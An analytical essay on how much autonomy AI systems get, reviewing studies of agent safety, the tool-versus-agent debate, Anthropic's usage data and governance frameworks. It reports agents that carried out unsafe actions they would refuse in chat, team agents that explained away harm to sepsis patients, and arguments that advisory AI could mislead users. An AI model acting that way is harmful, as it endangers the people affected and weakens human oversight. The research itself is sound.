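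Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. When they gave five models with freely available weights a matching request and the tools to carry it out, between 10% and 52% of the refused requests led to an unsafe action. Safety reminders helped some models more than others. The rate for Gemma 3 27B fell from 25% with a neutral prompt to 3% with a reminder, while the rate for Qwen3-14B fell from 63% to 39%. The wording of the matching requests differed slightly because they mentioned tools when tools were available.

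Those are fairly old or small models. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on ordinary office tasks where the danger is apparent only when facts from different screens are combined. For example, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

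These models usually had the information they needed to recognize the danger. When the user's request stated the danger in one sentence, they went ahead in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. They also identified the danger when researchers showed them the same pages and asked whether to continue. Some described the conflict in their reasoning and then confirmed the booking. Testing a model's safety by asking it about a situation may therefore poorly predict what it will do during a task.

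The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better, with harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. In three of the five configurations, this was partly because they did less work, completing only 24% to 66% of the matching safe tasks. GPT-6.1-sol with low reasoning effort, however, caused harm in 3.6% of runs while completing 84% of the safe tasks, so a model can complete most of its work and still have a low rate of harm.

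These results make it harder to apply one description of a model's propensities to every setting. BAITBENCH found that two models each cheated about equally often in different harnesses, but turning a chatbot into an agent is a bigger change than switching harnesses. Assessors therefore need to test a model's propensities with the tools and instructions it will have when deployed.

### One agent and a team of the same agents

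A company can also change how an agent behaves by putting it in a team with other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

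The agents couldn't treat 95% of the patients with sepsis and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, which brought the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent, and more capable models seemed to do worse in teams. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

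That pattern did not hold on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender meant to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

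Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole sepsis program and see whether it harmed patients. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Averaged across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the recommender.

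Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document of the whole system's safety requirements and for one programmer to be responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

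An autonomy scale based on the user's role can't record any of this. The user gives the same instructions and waits for a finished program whether it comes from one agent, an ordinary team, or a team with a member responsible for safety. All three arrangements would be at the same level, although their programs could miss very different numbers of patients.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and chose tasks in which safety and business goals conflicted. They also treated the single agent's balance between those goals as the target. Teams may behave differently when the safest program is also the cheapest.

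## Whether capable systems stay at low autonomy settings

To limit the damage a very capable model might do, a company could have it advise people and leave all the action to them. Morris and colleagues expect low autonomy levels to remain available, and sometimes preferable, however capable models become. Since at least 2012, people have argued in debates about "tool AI" over whether powerful systems would actually stay at those levels.

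### Karnofsky's proposal

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not plan to recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent, which chooses an action and carries it out. He thought it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the driver the best one and lets her decide whether to take it.

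Karnofsky divides a program into two steps. Both tools and agents first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace the instructions for executing the action with instructions for describing it, and he thought that nearly all modern software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for example, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each.

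This is close to the separation of capability from autonomy in "Levels of AGI", which appeared eleven years later. The quality of the first step is a capability, and the choice of second step is an autonomy setting. But Karnofsky also made a claim about propensity, that a tool of this kind might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to trick its user, because it has no goal that deception would advance. That isn't true of every system at a low autonomy level. For example, the bank's approval rule restricts its coding agent but doesn't change what the agent would do without it.

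Karnofsky allowed for some growth in autonomy. A tool that needed more data would at first recommend collecting it and explain why. Once experience had shown that particular steps worked, people could stop reviewing them and let the tool collect some kinds of data by itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the communication step is much harder than it sounds. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of sequences of moves, which nobody can read. If a system recommended a DNA sequence as a cancer treatment, biologists might be unable to check its reasons, so its designers would want it to give explanations that people can understand. To do that, it has to model its user and choose words for their effect on her. If the desired effect were defined slightly wrong, the system could favor a misleading answer.

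He also disputed the claim that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could read them. People notice the programs that request their input and overlook the rest. Designers usually leave people out of a decision when consulting them would be too slow or expensive, or would add too little.

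Yudkowsky's first point, an objection to the idea that tools are safe, seems right, since companion chatbots have done severe harm through words alone. This doesn't show that people can't keep a capable system in an advisory role, but his second point suggests that they often won't, because they will automate a decision whenever consulting a person isn't worth the trouble.

### Why agents might win

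Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops that second point into two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that a person in the loop limits how fast the whole system can go. Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the benefit of speeding up only part of a process. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time and the rest becomes k times faster, then

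overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k).

If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

The formula also implies that the incentive to remove the person grows as the model improves. Suppose a model takes 50 minutes to do a job and a reviewer takes 50 minutes to check it. Dropping the review halves the total time. If a new model does the job in 5 minutes, dropping the review cuts the total from 55 minutes to 5, a saving of 91%. The review may be as useful as before, but it now takes ten times as long as the job itself.

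Reviewers may also become less useful, as they did in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal. In other work, a person who can't improve a system's plan may still be needed to decide what it should achieve.

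Second, Branwen argues that agents will also be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. An adaptive trial, in which researchers use the results so far to decide what to do next, can often reach a conclusion with a fraction of the data that a fixed trial needs. AI systems similarly do better if they can choose which examples to study, how long to compute and when to look something up. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should be able to match any tool and sometimes beat it.

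Most of the actions in this argument, however, happen inside a computer. A model that decides which part of a document to read closely doesn't need permission to spend money. The argument therefore shows that good advisers will probably contain agent-like parts, but not that people will leave those advisers unsupervised. It is stronger when learning requires acting on the world, as in a laboratory where research would slow down if a scientist had to approve each experiment. It also weakens Karnofsky's assurance about trickery, since a system that has learned to plan may be able to plan how to trick its user.

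Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist because customers want results, such as arriving at a destination, and directions are only a substitute.

### Keeping the large decisions

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that competition would push people out of some decisions, but not all. Missile guidance and financial trading reward fast reactions, so he expected AI to control them directly. Strategic decisions are less urgent, have higher stakes and often involve unclear goals. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose one quickly if she has to. She can also approve in advance a strategy that lets machines respond immediately to certain events. Leaders would therefore give up little by keeping their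 authority.

Drexler's reply to the economic argument is a good one, because a person who makes only the large decisions takes up little of the total time. If the reviewer in the example needs only half a minute, dropping her saves about 1% of the time with the original model and 9% with one ten times faster. But with a model a hundred times faster than the original, she would again account for half the time. The reply therefore becomes weaker as the work around the large decisions gets faster.

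Drexler also doubted that anyone needs a single all-purpose agent. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no service requires every ability. A collection of more specialized systems, including some that develop new services, could be as general as an AGI. Some of these systems would be agents with bounded tasks. Drexler acknowledged that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it.

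His division between tactical and strategic decisions is hard to apply. The bank's coding agent makes hundreds of small choices about data formats and software libraries. None is important enough to bring to the board, but together they may determine which products the bank can offer in five years. An AI system that draws up the list of options also has a large influence on the strategy, even when a person makes the final choice.

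*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revives a proposal like Karnofsky's, with more attention to how a tool might fail. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world, not to please people or achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that its predictions could be used to design experiments, so scientific discovery wouldn't require agents trained by trial and error. If they are right, a tool could do much of what Branwen thought only an agent could do well.

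They take seriously the possibility that such a system could develop agency by accident. A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. One of their safeguards is to ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. Another is to keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world.

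The safety of a Scientist AI would come from how developers built it, so a label for the user's role couldn't record it. A Scientist AI might also lead to more autonomy in other systems. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A company with a reliable guardrail would have less reason to make a person approve each step. The automatic check in Claude Code already does a similar job, although it is a classifier rather than a Scientist AI.

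### How long people leave an agent alone

None of these authors had much evidence about how people would use capable general systems, because few such systems existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supplies some, drawn from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The study measured the length of each Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

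Most turns were short. The median was around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. But the very longest turns grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each model release. It takes this as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were coming to trust Claude and giving it more ambitious tasks while the product improved. This is plausible, but a smooth curve is weak evidence for it, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do and a seven-day average blurs sudden changes. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number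 of users grew quickly and people returned from holiday. The AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that they lengthened again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that capability mattered too.

As users gained experience, they also let Claude run without any manual approval more often, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times.

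These two trends are consistent if people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A new user can reject a command at the prompt, but an experienced user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt. Some interruptions therefore replace rejections, so the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users control the agent more closely. They may also be doing harder work. And people who found Claude unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

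Agents built by other companies showed a similar pattern. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A complex task can involve thousands of actions, and approving them all is impractical. The people who attempt such tasks may also be the ones who trust agents most.

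Claude ended many turns itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In 12% of cases, it needed a password or other access. Those stops are weak evidence of how long Claude could have worked alone, because a more capable system would have needed the same access.

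### Whether there is a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models could handle significantly more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, capable systems stay at lower autonomy than they could manage, at least for a while.

Part of the evidence is a comparison with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, and the difference could be misleading because the first measures a person's time and the second measures Claude's. If Claude worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in an hour, not much longer than 42 minutes.

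Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy for other reasons as well. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If output took up all of a 40-minute turn, the faster version would finish the same work in 16 minutes, and Claude would appear to have become less autonomous. Subagents shorten turns too, because they work in parallel. A turn can also be short because the job was small, such as a 20-second request to rename a variable, rather than because the user limited Claude's autonomy.

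Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is encouraging, but Claude may have become more capable over those months, so the figures don't show that the staff were intervening too much in August.

The reasons users gave for interrupting, as Claude classified them, also suggest that some of the apparent overhang isn't real. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Without it, the agent might have kept working on a mistaken assumption. In another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step themselves, which could well be unused autonomy. Researchers could test this directly by letting the agent finish a sample of interrupted tasks alone and comparing the results with what the user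 and agent achieved together.

Some overhang probably exists, because people take time to learn what a new system can do and default settings change slowly. Anthropic's data don't show how large it is, and they come from software development, where people can run the code to see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so people could reasonably keep autonomy low for longer.

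### Risk and autonomy in a million actions

If people choose autonomy sensibly, they should give agents less of it when mistakes would do serious harm. Anthropic looked for this pattern in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Claude gave each call two scores from 1 to 10, one for risk (how much harm would follow if something went wrong) and one for how independently the agent was working. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and plotted each cluster's average scores.

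| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a way to steal access keys inside ordinary software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

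Most clusters were low-risk, and autonomy varied widely. A few combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests, perhaps including the one at the top of the table. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

The plot's high-risk, high-autonomy corner is nearly empty, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that people deliberately limit autonomy in risky work. High-risk actions were rare at every level of autonomy, and nearly half of all calls were for software engineering. If agents are mostly fixing code that somebody can restore, that corner would be nearly empty even if nobody had thought about risk. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the sample, which is still about 8,000 actions.

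The scores are rough. Claude judged each action from its immediate context and couldn't tell whether a trade was real or simulated. The average risk of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading would seem too low if someone's savings were at stake. Averages can also hide a few dangerous actions in a mostly harmless cluster, and Anthropic left out clusters with too few customers, where unusual and possibly dangerous uses are most likely to be. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of actions with human involvement is probably below 73%.

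### One product at several levels

The Anthropic data cover one company's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used agent products from many companies, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It rates their autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from Level 1, where the user is an operator, to Level 5, where the user is an observer.

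| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy levels | When people can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3, with some modes higher | often after each turn |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | seldom during a task, though some ask before a payment or login |
| Business agents, during design | 13 | 1 to 2 | throughout, while a person sets up triggers, actions and limits |
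| Business agents, once running | the same 13 | 3 to 5 | often not at all during a task |

Many products don't have a single autonomy level. An ordinary conversation with a chat assistant is at Level 1, but the same assistant may do "deep research" at Levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question or take actions on websites from the same chat window, so the user can raise its autonomy level just by asking for something different. Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not realize when a request will have consequences outside the chat.

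The autonomy level of a business agent changes once its design is finished. During design, at Levels 1 to 3, an employee using HubSpot's Breeze fills in a template and decides what the agent may do. Once the agent is running, a new email or a database change can trigger it, and it may then work at Level 5. The employee has a lot of control but exercises it in advance, so whether it is enough depends on how well she foresees the situations the agent will meet.

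Almost all of the 30 products rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and can run at Level 5, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs at Levels 2 to 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Companies with access to similar models have built products that give users very different amounts of control, which is some of the best evidence that capability doesn't determine the autonomy level.

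The index can't show how often companies keep capable models in a purely advisory role, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that could reach at least Level 2. They also based their ratings on documentation and demonstrations without testing how the agents behaved, so the ratings describe how developers designed the agents.

More autonomous products didn't always have more safeguards. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent at Levels 4 to 5, ran without approval steps once a user started it, and Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it. Four of the 30 products, including Breeze, could act autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

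### A new default in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but notes that it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic gave large organizations more time and said it would notify their administrators before changing their default.

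Many users had already stopped approving every action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The share of users who had written rules to allow some commands automatically was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The new default therefore raises autonomy for people who used to approve each command, because they now leave most commands to an automatic check. It would lower autonomy for people who used to bypass all checks, since switching to auto mode would add one. But the switch is automatic only for people who had never chosen a default, and most of them were at the more cautious setting. People who had set their own default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

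Anthropic justified the change largely on safety grounds, since its automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. It also had commercial reasons. Writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) said that human review "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, which is almost exactly Branwen's economic argument. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so even short interruptions add up. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes, though the most productive programmers may also have been the most likely to turn it on.

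Branwen's argument doesn't predict what replaces the person. In this case it was a second model, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the extra computation it uses. That gives users in a hurry one less reason to turn the check off.

Other developers have made different choices. At the end of 2025, the terminal-based agents in Staufer and colleagues' index asked for approval before editing files or running commands. Breeze required approval by default when someone created an agent, although agents triggered by events could run without it. OpenAI's Codex offers both an automatic review mode and a "Full Access" mode. There is no industry standard, so someone who switches products may get a different amount of supervision without asking for it.

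### Who makes the choice

People can choose how much autonomy to give a system, since similar models now run at every level from operator to observer. Karnofsky was right that people can use powerful systems as tools, and millions do so whenever they ask a chatbot a question and decide what to do with the answer. But there is also pressure toward more autonomy, as Branwen correctly argued. People who use agents a lot tend to give them more freedom, and companies that sell agents have good reason to encourage this.

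Anthropic says that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. This is accurate but understates the developer's role, because the developer designs the product, chooses its default setting and trains the model to ask questions or continue without asking. Claude, for example, stops for clarification partly because Anthropic trained it to ask when a task is ambiguous. A user can change a setting, but only to an option the developer provides.

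An employee often has less choice than that, because administrators can fix the default for their whole organization or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. For business agents, the platform and its customer share the decision, although the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

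Competition makes it harder to keep capable systems at low autonomy settings. If one trading firm keeps a person involved in each decision and its rivals don't, it alone bears the cost of the delay, and it may lose business before its caution prevents any accidents. Karnofsky addressed a similar problem in 2012, when people told him that teams racing for power would build agents whatever anyone recommended. He replied that a team reckless enough to do so would probably ignore safety research too, and that security measures would be needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

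## Rules and procedures that use the two ratings

A company that wants to resist pressure to give AI systems more autonomy needs a procedure for choosing an autonomy level and keeping to it. The fullest published example comes from ExxonMobil, where Zheng and colleagues rate what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. ExxonMobil already reviewed AI projects using risk questionnaires and trained advisers, but found that this process needed updating for agents.

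### ExxonMobil's procedure

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | recognize patterns or do simple reasoning when called | a single local task each time a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | reason well enough to help people decide | give advice, while people take every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | carry out a workflow under supervision ("eyes on") |
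| 4 | plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | run whole operations, monitoring and adapting | act under policies that people set beforehand ("mind off") |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Assessors rate the capability of the whole system, including all the agents in it.
2. They take the autonomy level with the same number as the ceiling, so a C4 system can run at A4 at most.
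3. They ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level and ask again.
4. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the system before anyone can use it.

The assessors start at the highest autonomy level and work down, so they find the most autonomy the company can accept, which may be more than the job needs.

ExxonMobil has applied the ratings to two systems. One repairs gaps in the data that sensors send from drilling sites. When someone asks it to fix a gap, a supervising agent has one specialist agent locate the gap, another read the logs to find the cause, and a third start a job that fills in the missing data. Each specialist would be C3 by itself, but the system is C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them.

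ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, so a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them. At A4, a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, or lower its quality without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 acceptable because people can check the repaired data against an independent record and undo the repairs. These two safeguards depend on each other, since nobody will undo a bad repair until somebody notices it.

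The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 written reports a year. It searches records, interprets drawings and calculates the size of equipment a well needs. It is rated C3, but ExxonMobil runs it at A2, where it can only advise. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well, there is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against, and interpreting those conclusions often takes an engineer's judgment.

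Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is only a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. But an engineer will find it harder to notice a wrong conclusion without an independent record to check it against. The system's automatic checks, some of them based on physics, should stop some mistakes before an engineer sees them. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often either system makes errors or how often those errors are caught, so their cases show that a company can follow the procedure but not that it chose the right settings.

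The capability ratings also depend partly on design choices. The oil-field adviser falls short of C4 because its supervising agent follows an established workflow and sends each question to one specialist instead of making its own plan. Developers might have built a C4 system from the same models. A limit on how freely a system plans can therefore lower its capability rating in this framework, although it looks more like a limit on autonomy.

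### Where the ceiling fails

Zheng and colleagues say that a company may give a less capable system more freedom if its scope is tightly constrained. This is consistent with their ceilings if it means only that a C3 system might run at A3 while a C4 system elsewhere runs at A2, but not if it means that a narrow system may exceed its own ceiling.

The greenhouse controller, for example, would be C1 at best, which limits it to A1, where a person has to start every task. Yet it can safely run all summer by itself. The problem is that the autonomy levels combine the amount of supervision with the scope of the work. A1 covers a single local task under full human control, and A5 covers an organization's operations with no routine supervision, but no level covers a single local task with no supervision.

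The ceilings also follow largely from the wording of the capability levels. A C1 system can "provide results when called", which is nearly the definition of A1, and a C5 system can run entire operations independently. The levels describe what kind of work a system can do, but not how reliably it does it. An agent that plans and completes open-ended projects but gets half of them wrong could still be C4, and so have a ceiling of A4.

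Assessors therefore have to account for unreliability when they ask whether the risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil's developers also address it in the design of the data-repair system by limiting each specialist agent's reasoning to three or four steps, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake that ruins the job.

### Certificates for outsiders

ExxonMobil's ratings bind only ExxonMobil, but Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that others could rely on. It would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

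Other developers and agents could read an agent's certificate before working with it. Someone building a team of agents could then avoid choosing only Level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or only Level 5 agents, which might hardly communicate.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", modeled on the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. For a Level 3 certificate, the developer would set out what must be true of a Level 3 agent, argue with evidence that it is true of this one, and state the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer would have to show that the agent goes no higher than Level 3. The certifier would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Assisted evaluation wouldn't be enough for this, because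 it measures how much help an agent needs.

A certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed. For example, an agent given a tool for editing databases might need approval in new situations. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could change how it divides work with its user. The developer would then have to apply again, although the certifier could process minor updates quickly.

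This rule makes sense for agents that decide when to consult someone, since a new model may consult people less often, but it would burden products that change every few weeks. For instance, Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode safer by strengthening its classifier, but under this rule the change might have required a new certificate.

Users can also change an agent's autonomy without the developer doing anything. At Level 4, they choose which actions need their approval. If a user removes every approval requirement, the agent is effectively at Level 5, even if its certificate lists a lower level.

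A certifier could base the certificate on the highest autonomy level any user can reach. That would be accurate, but a product with a mode that skips all checks would get a Level 5 certificate even if most of its users approved every action. Alternatively, the certifier could certify one configuration, and the software could mark the certificate as invalid whenever a user changed the settings. Other people would then have to trust the software's report of its own settings.

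A third possibility is to let users add restrictions but not remove them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a similar arrangement in which an organization decides which actions always need approval and users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. A certifier would then mainly need to test the least restrictive configuration. Developers might resist this because many customers want fewer prompts, as did the Claude Code users who bypassed all permission checks.

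Even a locked setting guarantees only that the agent requests approval. A user could write a script that approves every request, and because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, an automatic approver might count as a user.

### Two ways of sorting systems into risk tiers

Some procedures use a system's autonomy to determine how strictly to control it, rather than to determine how much autonomy it should have. In the TrustX framework, Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, access to other systems, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at autonomy Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if it scores 2 on any dimension and low-risk if it scores 1 on all of them.

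Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score and place agents with an average of at least 1.5 in the medium tier. But the average never changes the result, because an agent can't average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on something.

Liu and colleagues defend the strict rule on the grounds that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. But under this rule, the tiers don't separate systems very well. When they scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent, four came out as high-risk, three as medium and none as low. A tool that only suggests code was in the same tier as an agent that makes payments.

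The payment agent also seems to be in the wrong tier. Liu and colleagues gave it 1 for "action authority", a score meant for agents that only read or advise. Under their own criteria, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would make the payment agent high-risk. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and may vary between assessors.

The framework includes checklists of what an agent can do, with 20 items for coding assistants, but these don't affect the tier. Two agents with the same access and autonomy would therefore get the same tier even if one had a much more capable model. As in the invented example of the improving model, their risks could be very different.

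Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, do count capability. They want to decide who may have access to a system. Almost anyone could use a Tier 1 system, Tier 2 users might have to register, and only vetted organizations could use Tier 3, whose weights nobody could publicly download. The formula is

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S),

where the four terms are the tiers that the system's capability, autonomy, domain of use, and intended purpose and safety record would each give it. If its capability indicates Tier 2 and its autonomy indicates Tier 3, it goes in Tier 3.

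Toh and Jain's autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 count toward placing a system in Tier 3. The scale mixes permission with ability, because Level 1 has a person confirm the use of tools, while Level 4 describes what a system "can" do.

This mixture causes trouble when an assessor is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the confirmation step. Toh and Jain themselves argue that a safety evaluation of a published model gives little information about the versions people make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The assessor therefore needs a rating of the model's ability alone.

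Taking the maximum also means that limiting a model's autonomy doesn't lower its tier if another rating is already high. A model in Tier 3 because of its capability stays there even if the developer adds an approval step. That is reasonable for deciding who may have the model, since someone else might remove the step. It would be a poor way to decide how the bank should supervise its coding agent, because the approval step may prevent much of the harm in that case.

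Toh and Jain propose having independent bodies assign the tiers, because no outsider verifies the tiers that developers assign themselves. ExxonMobil's procedure and the TrustX framework are mainly tools for organizations that do their own assessments.

### Autonomy in European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, and both refer to autonomy. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. This description combines permission to act alone with the ability to do so. The definition requires no particular level of autonomy because it only determines which systems the law covers.

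The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models treat autonomy mainly as a property of the model. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to society. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but a model can also qualify in other ways (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*). Annex XIII of the 2024 text lists the criteria for that decision, which include the results of capability evaluations, covering the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The model's provider is responsible for meeting these duties, although its customers may later connect the model to quite different tools.

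Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder and colleagues, criticizes this approach as too focused on capability. It argues that capabilities make certain actions possible, but that the risk also depends on where people deploy the system and how much control they keep.

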